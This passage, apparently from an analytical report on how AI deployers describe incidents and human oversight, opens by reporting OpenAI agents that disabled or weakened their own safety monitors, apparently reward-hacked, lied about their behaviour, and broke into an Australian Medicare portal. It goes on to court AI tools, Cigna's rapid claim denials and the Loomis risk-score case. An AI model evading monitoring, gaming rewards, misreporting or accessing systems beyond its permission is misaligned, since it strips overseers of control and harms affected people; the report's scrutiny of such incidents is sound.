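To its credit, OpenAI gave both a mild explanation and a worse one as possibilities. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring, and that it had seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off.

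OpenAI did not rank the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That may be right if severity means damage, because the agents were working on internal tasks. But a company depends on its monitors to find other incidents, so weakening them makes every count of incidents less reliable, including the count of 19.

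The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a cause for the Hugging Face hack that is less flattering to OpenAI. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that the company's training probably rewarded cheating whenever the scoring program failed to notice it. Such training could also produce over-persistent agents, so the two explanations are compatible. But attributing the hack to "over-persistence" directs attention to a trait of the agent rather than to something the company built, such as a faulty reward.

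The word "benign" does not seem to have softened the headlines much. ABC News and The Korea Times both reported that the agents had disabled their own monitoring, and Collins (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* that agents lying about their behaviour "should concern everyone". A few headlines can't show what reporters would have written if OpenAI had chosen a harsher word.

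### The Australian Medicare breach

An incident in Australia can be examined more closely because the government has since tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next.

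| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

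OpenAI emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The company disclosed in the email that a model had got into the server, read parts of some internal files and created a small test file, and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. An official who read the whole email could learn that a break-in had occurred, but "vulnerability" usually means a weakness that somebody has spotted. The agency's staff began by checking whether the weakness was real, and their security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The prime minister's later media release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), said that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" government websites.

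The mild wording may have slowed officials down, but the choice of inbox explains the delay equally well, since nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. The wording slowed them by nine days at most, whereas 83 days had passed before OpenAI sent anything. OpenAI has a partial excuse for the first 54 days, because it found the incident in a retrospective review covering billions of agent runs. It then waited at least another 29 days before telling the agency.

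OpenAI said publicly that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had reached personal details. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, noted that investigators were still working out the full extent of the breach. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems were potentially affected.

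By November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese largely agreed with the company about the damage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes him calling the breach "minor in terms of direct implications" but also "completely unacceptable". Albanese accepted that this agent had done little harm, but a similar agent could do more harm elsewhere, and the company had taken months to report the breach. Even if OpenAI's statement about personal data was entirely true, it would not answer either objection.

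Albanese's agreement is also weaker confirmation than it appears. The victim of a breach would normally contradict a company that understated it, but the agent had broken into a government website, so the government had its own reason to call the damage minor. The tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The defence minister said that the government's review of the incident showed "really good cybersecurity protections", but the government has published only the recommendations, and Albanese suggested that it was withholding the full report for national security reasons.

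None of this prevented scrutiny for long. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting of AI safety incidents. It also announced an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) describes as a response to the breach. The regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents.

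That emphasis on speed suggests that the delay mattered more than the wording. So does Albanese's complaint that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The delay seems to have reduced scrutiny at first, by keeping Australian investigators away for almost three months, and then increased it by giving the government a grievance. It is uncertain how much the delay added to the government's response. The government had been getting tougher on AI even before the breach, according to The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026), and the first incident of its kind in the country might have brought a strong response even if OpenAI had reported it the next morning.

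### Google DeepMind on its own progress

Companies can also play down what a system can do, for instance by labelling a released model a "preview", or play down how much AI contributes to their research. Outsiders care about this contribution because AI that helps to build its successors might improve faster than people can supervise it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

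The company's October and November statements may be about different things, although the second looks like an admission that the first minimised. The October report was about whether progress had accelerated, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about where progress came from. Suppose a laboratory's models gained ten points a year on some test before AI helped with the research, and still gain ten now. If the research has become harder and people alone would now manage only six, AI accounts for four of the ten points. AI is then a major factor in progress, even though progress has not sped up.

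The October report credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment, which is harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's interview. He may have had other gains in mind, or the company may have changed its view within a few weeks. An estimate of AI's share in each gain, made the same way both times, would settle this. Without that estimate, a regulator who read only the October report would see less reason to ask about self-improvement than one who read only the interview.

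### Risks that companies leave unmentioned

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for omissions on a much larger scale. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, and collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. They recorded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Any statement recognising that a risk existed or was relevant counted, even if it described no response. They compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk.

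Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Of the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent, plus or minus 8 points, acknowledged none. The table shows some of the results for the top 100.

| Risk | Companies acknowledging it | Among the five risks experts judged most severe? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
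| Loss of privacy | 26% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception | 4% | Yes |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% | Yes |
| Concentration of power in those who control AI | 0% | Yes |

Across all the risks, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was close to zero (−0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.54 to 0.28), so it would be wrong to conclude that companies hide the worst risks. Companies may have innocent reasons for much of their silence. They use annual reports to tell investors what threatens the company, and a food manufacturer has little reason to discuss the concentration of power among AI developers. Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it.

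That excuse is less convincing for the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the problem behind OpenAI's incident reports. The sample covered only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI, whose disclosures would have counted in its favour. The researchers also gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, months before the Hugging Face hack made misalignment front-page news.

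Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some action to reduce AI risk and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described precautions without acknowledging a risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot distinguish a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them. They add that companies that disclose risks may attract criticism, which gives others a reason to stay silent. The study did not examine whether silence reduces scrutiny.

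### Experiments on playing down a crisis

*"Rogue machines" and crisis communication* (Prahl and Goh, 2021) examines how companies publicly respond when their AI systems fail. Such research can describe what companies say, but only experiments can show how the public would have reacted to a different response.

Crisis researchers use the term "diminish" for responses that admit something went wrong but play down the damage or the company's responsibility. Coombs (2007), in *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis*, recommends such responses mainly for accidents at companies without a history of similar trouble. For companies with past crises, he leans more towards apology and compensation. By that standard, "benign" was a risky word for OpenAI, which had already disclosed more than a dozen incidents.

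Experimental results on minimisation conflict. *Prescribing versus describing* tested Benoit's five strategies, and the results favoured reducing offensiveness, which includes minimisation. *Restoring reputations in times of crisis* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke, 2010) compared denying, diminishing and making amends in an experiment with 316 people. Making amends helped the company's reputation most, and matching the response to the type of crisis, as Coombs advises, made no significant difference.

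Both experiments measured reputation rather than scrutiny. Accepting that an incident was minor does not necessarily make people lose interest in it. Albanese accepted that the Medicare breach was minor and announced a regulator at the same press conference.

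## Describing a system by its task

Deployers often use task framing, which describes a system by the step it performs, such as summarising, ranking or drafting, rather than by the outcome it influences. The imaginary housing office combined this framing with a denial when it said that its software never refused applications and only ranked them.

A task description is often the most accurate one, because engineers build and test software for a particular step. They can count the words a transcription program gets wrong, but the program's effect on verdicts also depends on judges, lawyers and witnesses. A description based on outcomes can be badly exaggerated, as the Estonian "robot judge" was. Brookings recommended a form of task framing when it advised lawmakers to write that systems "score" or "rank".

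Task framing is also an easy way to mislead because it is accurate, so critics have no false statement to refute. Words like "sort" and "summarise" suggest clerical work of little consequence, but the consequences depend on what people do with the output, which the description leaves out. Deployers can also have a legal motive for describing a system this way, since some laws exempt systems that perform only preparatory tasks.

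### Four stages of automation

Researchers who study how people work with machines describe more exactly where a system enters a piece of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system might do all of the analysis and leave the selection entirely to a person. The table applies the four stages to courts.

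| Stage | Examples in a court | How it can constrain what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Transcribing a hearing, searching a case file | A judge cannot weigh a document that the search missed |
| Analysing information | Summarising statements, ranking cases by readiness | People may look only at what the analysis puts in front of them |
| Selecting a decision | Proposing a hearing date | Staff may accept the proposal without considering other dates |
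| Carrying out the decision | Issuing a payment order | A mistake may take effect before anyone notices it |

A statement that an AI system "does not decide" covers only the selection stage.

Small errors in the early stages can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program leaves an important fact out of 2 percent of its summaries, and that a case file contains 50 documents. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all 50 summaries are complete is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The judge would begin nearly two out of three cases with at least one important fact missing from the summaries.

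The judge can recover that fact by reading the originals. Early stages constrain later ones only to the extent that people rely on the output, and a system can change how much they do. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a judge given summaries of 50 documents may read the documents differently, or read fewer of them.

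### Three announcements about courts

Courts are a good test of task framing because nearly everyone agrees that a judge should make the final decision. On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), promising that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making". *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists a range of tasks on which judges had already piloted AI.

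In June the UK's Ministry of Justice announced new tools for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. In August Jamaica's chief justice, Bryan Sykes, told a judicial retreat that AI was "not about replacing judges or registrars or any staff member", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Chief Justice* (2026).

| Announcement | Tasks named | Objection answered | Left open |
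|---|---|---|---|
| Judiciary of England and Wales, October 2026 | Summarising, transcribing, redacting, writing in plain language, building chronologies, analysing documents, administration | AI will replace judges | What a summary or chronology omits, and whether the parties will know that a judge used one |
| Ministry of Justice, June 2026 | Legal research, case analysis, identifying trial-ready cases, grouping similar hearings | Computers will judge defendants, or courts will use untested software | Which cases the tools overlook, and who waits longer as a result |
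| Chief justice of Jamaica, August 2026 | Managing information, spotting patterns, finding missing documents and urgent matters | AI will replace judges and court staff | Which urgent matters the software misses, and who waits behind those it finds |

All three announcements address the fear that machines will replace judges, which some people do hold. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, accepts AI for summarising large volumes of material but argues that it must never replace human judges, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. The judiciary has promised almost exactly what he asks for.

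Lawyers in the criminal courts had other worries. Andrew Thomas, vice-chairman of the Criminal Bar Association, responded to the June announcement by saying that "no one is suggesting that justice can be dispensed by a computer". He wanted checks on the tools and clear guidance on using them safely (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*). The ministry had partly addressed this by promising to try the tools in controlled settings before considering them for the courts.

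Sykes was speaking to people who work in the courts, so it was reasonable to begin with their jobs. He also told them to guard against bias and to understand the technology's limitations. But he described uses for AI in general and no particular system, which leaves a litigant with little to test. His example of software that flags urgent matters would reduce delay for people whose matters are flagged, but someone whose urgent matter it misses might wait longer than before if staff come to rely on the flags.

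### What a summary leaves out

The judiciary backs its promise with substantial safeguards. It forbids using AI to decide outcomes or to replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess new products and uses before they go ahead. Rose adds that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and that judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled.

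The most useful safeguard against a bad summary is the older practice of reading the original documents, where a judge can find facts that the summary left out. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges that they "must always read the underlying documents".

This rule also limits how much time a summary can save. If a court reports large savings, its judges may be reading less of the original material, or they may be reading it faster because they know from the summary what to look for. The savings alone don't prove that anyone has broken the rule.

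*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a Home Office test of AI summaries of asylum interviews. Officials with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a saving of 32 percent by their own account. Specialists checked every summary before officials used it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete.

None of the officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced or could influence their decisions, because the summaries did not replace any stage of the process. They were applying task framing to their own work. Their assurance is weak evidence, since people can't easily notice the influence of a fact they never saw. The Home Office's quality checks are better evidence. They found that a similar proportion of decisions held up with and without the summaries, but specialists had already removed the bad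 summaries, so the result may not hold if a wider rollout drops that step.

Outsiders can question a summary only if they know it exists. Sargeant reports that in September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used Microsoft's Copilot. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and did all the evaluation personally. Other judges may do the same without mentioning it, because the 2025 guidance does not generally require them to describe their preparatory work.

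There is a respectable case for this. Judges have long relied on notes by clerks and assistants without listing them, and an appeal court examines the judge's reasons, not the notes. The parties also know their own evidence and may notice that a judgment ignores part of it. But they cannot tell whether the judge considered that part and rejected it, or relied on a summary that left it out. They could at least ask if the judgment included a sentence disclosing the summary.

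The form of assistance also matters. Sargeant cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 American law students. Those who received AI highlighting finished their tasks 30 percent faster with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference to performance. A deployer could describe either tool as "helping lawyers read documents", but highlighting leaves the rest of the text on the page.

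A tool can also be safer because of when it is used. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described using Copilot to look for inconsistencies in draft judgments. By then the judge has studied the evidence and written down a conclusion. If Copilot misses an inconsistency, the draft is no worse than before, as long as the judge does not check it less carefully because Copilot found nothing.

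### Who waits when software ranks cases

Listing a case means deciding when and where a court will hear it. The Ministry of Justice's June announcement included a tool to help judges find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. A minister had separately told the UK Parliament about pilots at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts, where software would help listing officers estimate how long cases will take.

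Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, described the plans as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". The Law Society Gazette's *The lady chief justice says she expects 'enormous opportunities'* also reports that she suggested AI might eventually predict which cases will "crack", meaning end without a full trial, often because the defendant pleads guilty. She pointed out that good listing officers already do this. Calling this work "laundry" understates its difficulty and importance, because it takes skill and a wrong prediction can lose somebody a trial date.

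According to Scottish Legal News, the ministry stressed that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making. This is accurate if it refers to verdicts and sentences. But the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts*, in force since October 2026, defines listing as "a judicial responsibility and function" and recognises that decisions about timing and priority directly affect fairness. Under that definition, a tool that identifies trial-ready cases for judges has a role in a judicial decision. Carr was more careful, saying that listing decisions "will remain a judicial function" (quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *'Game changing' AI listing to help clear court backlog*, 2026), which leaves room for software to inform them.

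The new rules direct judges to set priorities by the human impact of delay (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*). Readiness is a different criterion. A list sorted by readiness could place a dispute that can wait above an urgent case with a frightened child witness, because only the dispute has all its papers in order. The list could therefore lead staff to depart from the judges' priorities, unless they use it only after identifying the urgent cases.

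An invented example shows which ranking mistakes staff can correct. A court has 1,000 cases waiting, and 300 are ready for trial. A tool ranks them all by how ready they appear. Staff have time to read the top 200 files, and they set a trial date for every case they find ready.

| Invented figures | Ready | Not ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200, which staff read | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other 800, which nobody reads | 120 | 680 | 800 |
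| All cases | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Staff set dates for 180 cases and reject 20. As far as they can see, the tool is right 90 percent of the time, and a person has approved every date. But another 120 cases were ready and got no date because nobody opened their files. Like the housing office's software, the tool "decided" nothing, but its ranking determined that all 800 would wait. Human review lets staff remove unready cases from the top of the list, but not find ready ones in the part they never read.

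The court may still be right to use the tool. Staff picking 200 files at random would expect to find only 60 ready cases, so the ranking triples the number of dates they can set. Fewer courtrooms would stand empty, and the average wait could fall.

Whether the ranking is fair depends on who is in the group of 120. The tool may score readiness partly by how neatly a file is organised, and many of the 120 may be defendants without lawyers. If so, it would rank them low again next month. The court could find out by having staff also read a random 50 of the other 800 files. At these rates, staff would find seven or eight ready cases and could check what they had in common. Defendants would learn far more from the published result than from an assurance that judges remain in charge of listing.

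No such figures exist for the real tools. Researchers have surveyed the public about AI at different stages of judging, but Sargeant found no study of how AI affected people whose cases it had helped to triage, advise on or decide in a UK justice setting. The review focused on civil, family and administrative justice, where only 7 of 45 tools had any publicly available evaluation. Modest descriptions may have contributed to this lack of scrutiny, but so might the speed of the rollout and the shortage of independent evaluators.

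### Transcription with a recording to check

Sometimes people need only the name of the task. The New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) reports that transcripts of criminal hearings in England and Wales can take weeks and cost hundreds or even several thousand pounds, and that the courts service will study whether AI can produce them faster and more cheaply. If a court announced that "AI transcribes our hearings", kept the audio recordings and let the parties listen to them, that description would be sufficient and fair.

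The software will make mistakes. Sargeant cites researchers who found that general-purpose speech recognition turned "my lady" into "melody" and "all rise" into "all right" in recordings of the UK Supreme Court. Most readers would spot those errors, but a missing "not" in a witness's answer would be harder to see and much more serious. A party who remembers the answer can still find the passage, play ten seconds of audio and prove the mistake, without inspecting the software or trusting the court's account of it.

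Transcription is safer than summarising because a transcript should contain everything people said, so any gap is an error. A summary has to leave most things out, so people can disagree about whether a particular omission was a mistake. Someone harmed by a transcription error can also compare the transcript with the recording. A defendant among the 800 unread cases has nothing comparable to check, and knows only that no trial date has arrived. Coming early in the process doesn't by itself make a task safer, since searching a file for documents comes just as early as transcription and can hide a great deal.

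Deployers can use the word "transcription" for tools that do more than transcribe. The Ministry of Justice describes one such pilot, Justice Transcribe, in the Justice AI Unit's *Our Work*. The tool records what people say at hearings and turns it into "structured case notes". Writing notes means choosing what to include, so the tool analyses information as well as gathering it. The risk that it invents content is also greater than a reader might expect from the name. In research on social care that Sargeant cites, an AI transcription tool produced references to suicidal thoughts that nobody had expressed.

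The ministry has not yet published the official transparency record for its court transcription tool, which the Justice AI Unit's *AI Action Plan Explorer* lists as in progress. The most important detail it could include for people in those hearings is whether the court keeps the recording and full transcript with the notes, and lets them see all three.

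## The claim that a human makes the final decision

UnitedHealth and the judiciary of England and Wales both say that a person, not the system, makes the final decision. This claim reassures people because a person can notice mistakes and consider circumstances that the software ignores. But whether the person does either depends on the conditions of the review, which announcements seldom describe.

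### What a reviewer needs

The claim is credible only if the reviewer has time to examine the case, information beyond the system's output, authority to change the result, and freedom to disagree without being penalised. The review may fail if any one of these is missing. A doctor with full authority and the complete patient file can't assess a case in two seconds, and a clerk who sees only a score can't find the mistake in it, even with an hour to look.

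Penalties are the hardest of these to see from outside, because few employers write down a rule against disagreeing with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that reviewers have real authority only if overriding the system carries "no career cost under a throughput metric" (a count of the cases they finish). If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of justification, each disagreement slightly lowers the measured performance of a reviewer judged on speed. Managers can also judge reviewers by how closely they follow the system's output, as naviHealth did with its targets for length of stay.

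Laws and official guidance are usually vaguer than this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having somebody click "approve". Another 14 stress human discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

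### Green's argument that oversight protects bad tools

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people are bad at the job the policies give them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk-scoring tools, but typically to detain people the tool would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces the tendency to defer to a machine but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green also thinks the task is nearly impossible by design, since agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

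The other flaw, according to Green, is that a promise of human review reduces scrutiny by making officials and the public comfortable with tools they would not otherwise accept, and by moving blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the employees who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

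The chief was partly right, because the investigators could have been more thorough. But he and the vendors had given them a tool with that error rate. Green is writing here about who officially answers for a failure, not about whether the public blames judges less when they use algorithms.

Green has much stronger evidence that people review algorithms badly than that review policies reduce scrutiny. Many experiments and field studies show the first problem, but Green supports the second with reasoning and examples, and doesn't compare how often outsiders investigate agencies that promise human review and agencies that don't.

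### When review works

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls to a child welfare hotline by the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, discusses research on child welfare screeners who departed from an algorithm's recommendations. But it also cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The 2026 paper associates such failures with oversight that is "mechanical rather than discretionary".

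The information available to the human also seems to matter. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers then trained a model on details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. These details improved the model's predictions of what the better judges would do but worsened its predictions for the others, which suggests that the better judges were using relevant facts the algorithm lacked. The review is cautious about the wider evidence, citing one assessment that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies.

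It may also help to make people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, an approach Green considers promising. People do not always defer to algorithms. In a laboratory study cited in *Man and machine*, participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases.

Accurate systems create a different difficulty. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops on designing the reviewer's job, where the organisers told participants that organisations use only AI systems that perform very well, which makes their errors hard to detect. If a system makes one mistake in 200 cases, a reviewer who handles 40 a day will see about one mistake per working week. It is hard to stay alert for errors that rare, and a deployer that wants credit for human review should be able to explain how its reviewers do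 it.

### Agreement with the output seen and unseen

The most common figure offered as evidence about review is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. If staff at a benefits office change 4 percent of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be so good that little needs changing, or the staff may be approving whatever it recommends. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. But under that rule, an office with an excellent tool and careful staff would look as bad as one with passive staff.

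The office can separate these explanations by having reviewers decide a random sample of cases blind, without seeing the tool's output. It then makes one subtraction:

*effect of seeing the output = agreement when reviewers see it − agreement when they judge blind*

| Invented figures | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when reviewers see the output | 96% | 96% |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
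| Agreement when reviewers judge blind | 78% | 95% |
| Effect of seeing the output | 18 points | 1 point |

Both offices could announce the same override rate. In Office B, reviewers would have made nearly all the same decisions without the tool. In Office A, reviewers would have disagreed with the tool in 220 of 1,000 cases if they had decided alone, but they disagree in only 40 when they see its answer, a drop of 18 percentage points. The test need not be large, because with 200 cases decided with the tool's answer and 200 without it, the margin of error on that drop would be about 6 points either way.

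The reviewers in Office A may still be right to defer to the tool. If each decision is yes or no, either the tool or the blind reviewer is correct in each of those 180 cases. If independent experts side with the tool in 150 of them, showing reviewers its output prevents 150 mistakes and causes 30. If the experts side with it in only 60, showing the output prevents 60 and causes 120. Either way, the office can't cite its 96 percent figure as independent confirmation that the tool is right.

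High blind agreement can also be misleading. If the tool and the reviewers each approve 90 percent of applications, they will agree 82 percent of the time even if both choose at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The office should therefore report how often they agree on refusals, which cause most of the harm.

Researchers also use the rate at which people agree with an AI, although it is ambiguous. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, used it to measure automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The experiment also recorded participants' accuracy, which helps interpret the agreement rate because people who accept bad recommendations make more mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* instead tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. This shows the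 algorithm's influence without having to establish whether the person or the algorithm was right.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Sometimes reviewers spend so little time on each case that a blind test is unnecessary. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, described a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. It checks whether Cigna accepts the tests and procedures on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the software flags the claim and a company doctor signs the denial. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

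At 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. A single medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

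Each claim may have received even less than 1.2 seconds of attention, since a former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patient records. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. The doctors may have had the authority to refuse, but they lacked the time and information to know when they should.

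Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. The last point is true in a narrow sense. Nick van Terheyden, whose case opened the article, had already had his blood test when Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

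PxDx applied a fixed list, and Alan Muney, the former executive who led its creation, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If the list is sound, having a doctor reread every mismatch adds expense and little benefit. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature. Van Terheyden, a physician himself, became suspicious, but most patients would have less reason to suspect that software had made the decision.

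The executives who chose what to put on the list had more influence over denials than the doctors who later signed them in batches. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, for which it had been paying every claim without review. Its officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year, and Cigna added the test.

Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals were unlikely to expose a bad rule quickly. ProPublica later reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had written to the company about prior authorisation denials, where about 80 percent of appeals succeeded. She suggested that if PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. The 80 percent figure is a good reason to ask for the PxDx figures, but not a substitute for them.

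### A risk score that was "not determinative"

Human review can also persuade a court to allow a tool. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, rated him high risk. The judge cited the COMPAS report and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence without a dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

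Under the court's conditions, judges may consider a score when assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but the score must not determine whether the offender goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must also list the concerns raised about the tool. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who finds that supervision would be unsafe has few options left besides prison.

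According to the court's opinion, available at FindLaw, the trial judge had explained that "other independent factors" supported his consideration of the scores, so their use "was not determinative". But other factors can support a decision that the judge would not have reached without the score. A judge torn between probation and prison might choose prison after seeing a high score. The judge could then truthfully list the offence and the defendant's record as reasons, even though the score determined the choice.

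A better test is whether the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the trial judge said it would have been. He may have been right, but he had already seen the score, and Green cites evidence that algorithms change how people decide without their noticing. Judges could provide stronger evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the risk report, so an appeal court could see any change.

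Green finds the ruling circular, because a score that may not alter any decision is not worth showing to judges. This goes slightly too far, since a score could help set the terms of supervision, and it can carry some weight without deciding most cases. But across thousands of cases, even a small weight will decide some of the close ones, and those defendants cannot know that theirs were close. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, thought that a high score would in practice make a lenient sentence much less likely.

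Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted trial courts to record more about COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses, which would have kept attention on the tool itself. Its maker, equivant, announced in the headline of its own account, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, but the company also quoted the court's condition that judges observe the "limitations and cautions".

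### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how a deployer can state the limits of human review in advance. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults an app whose AI issues initial prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of "physician oversight". The company published the details, which ABC News quoted in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

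| Stage | What doctors do | If the AI chooses the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient receives it | A doctor can stop it |
| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The patient may already be using it, but a doctor should find it soon |
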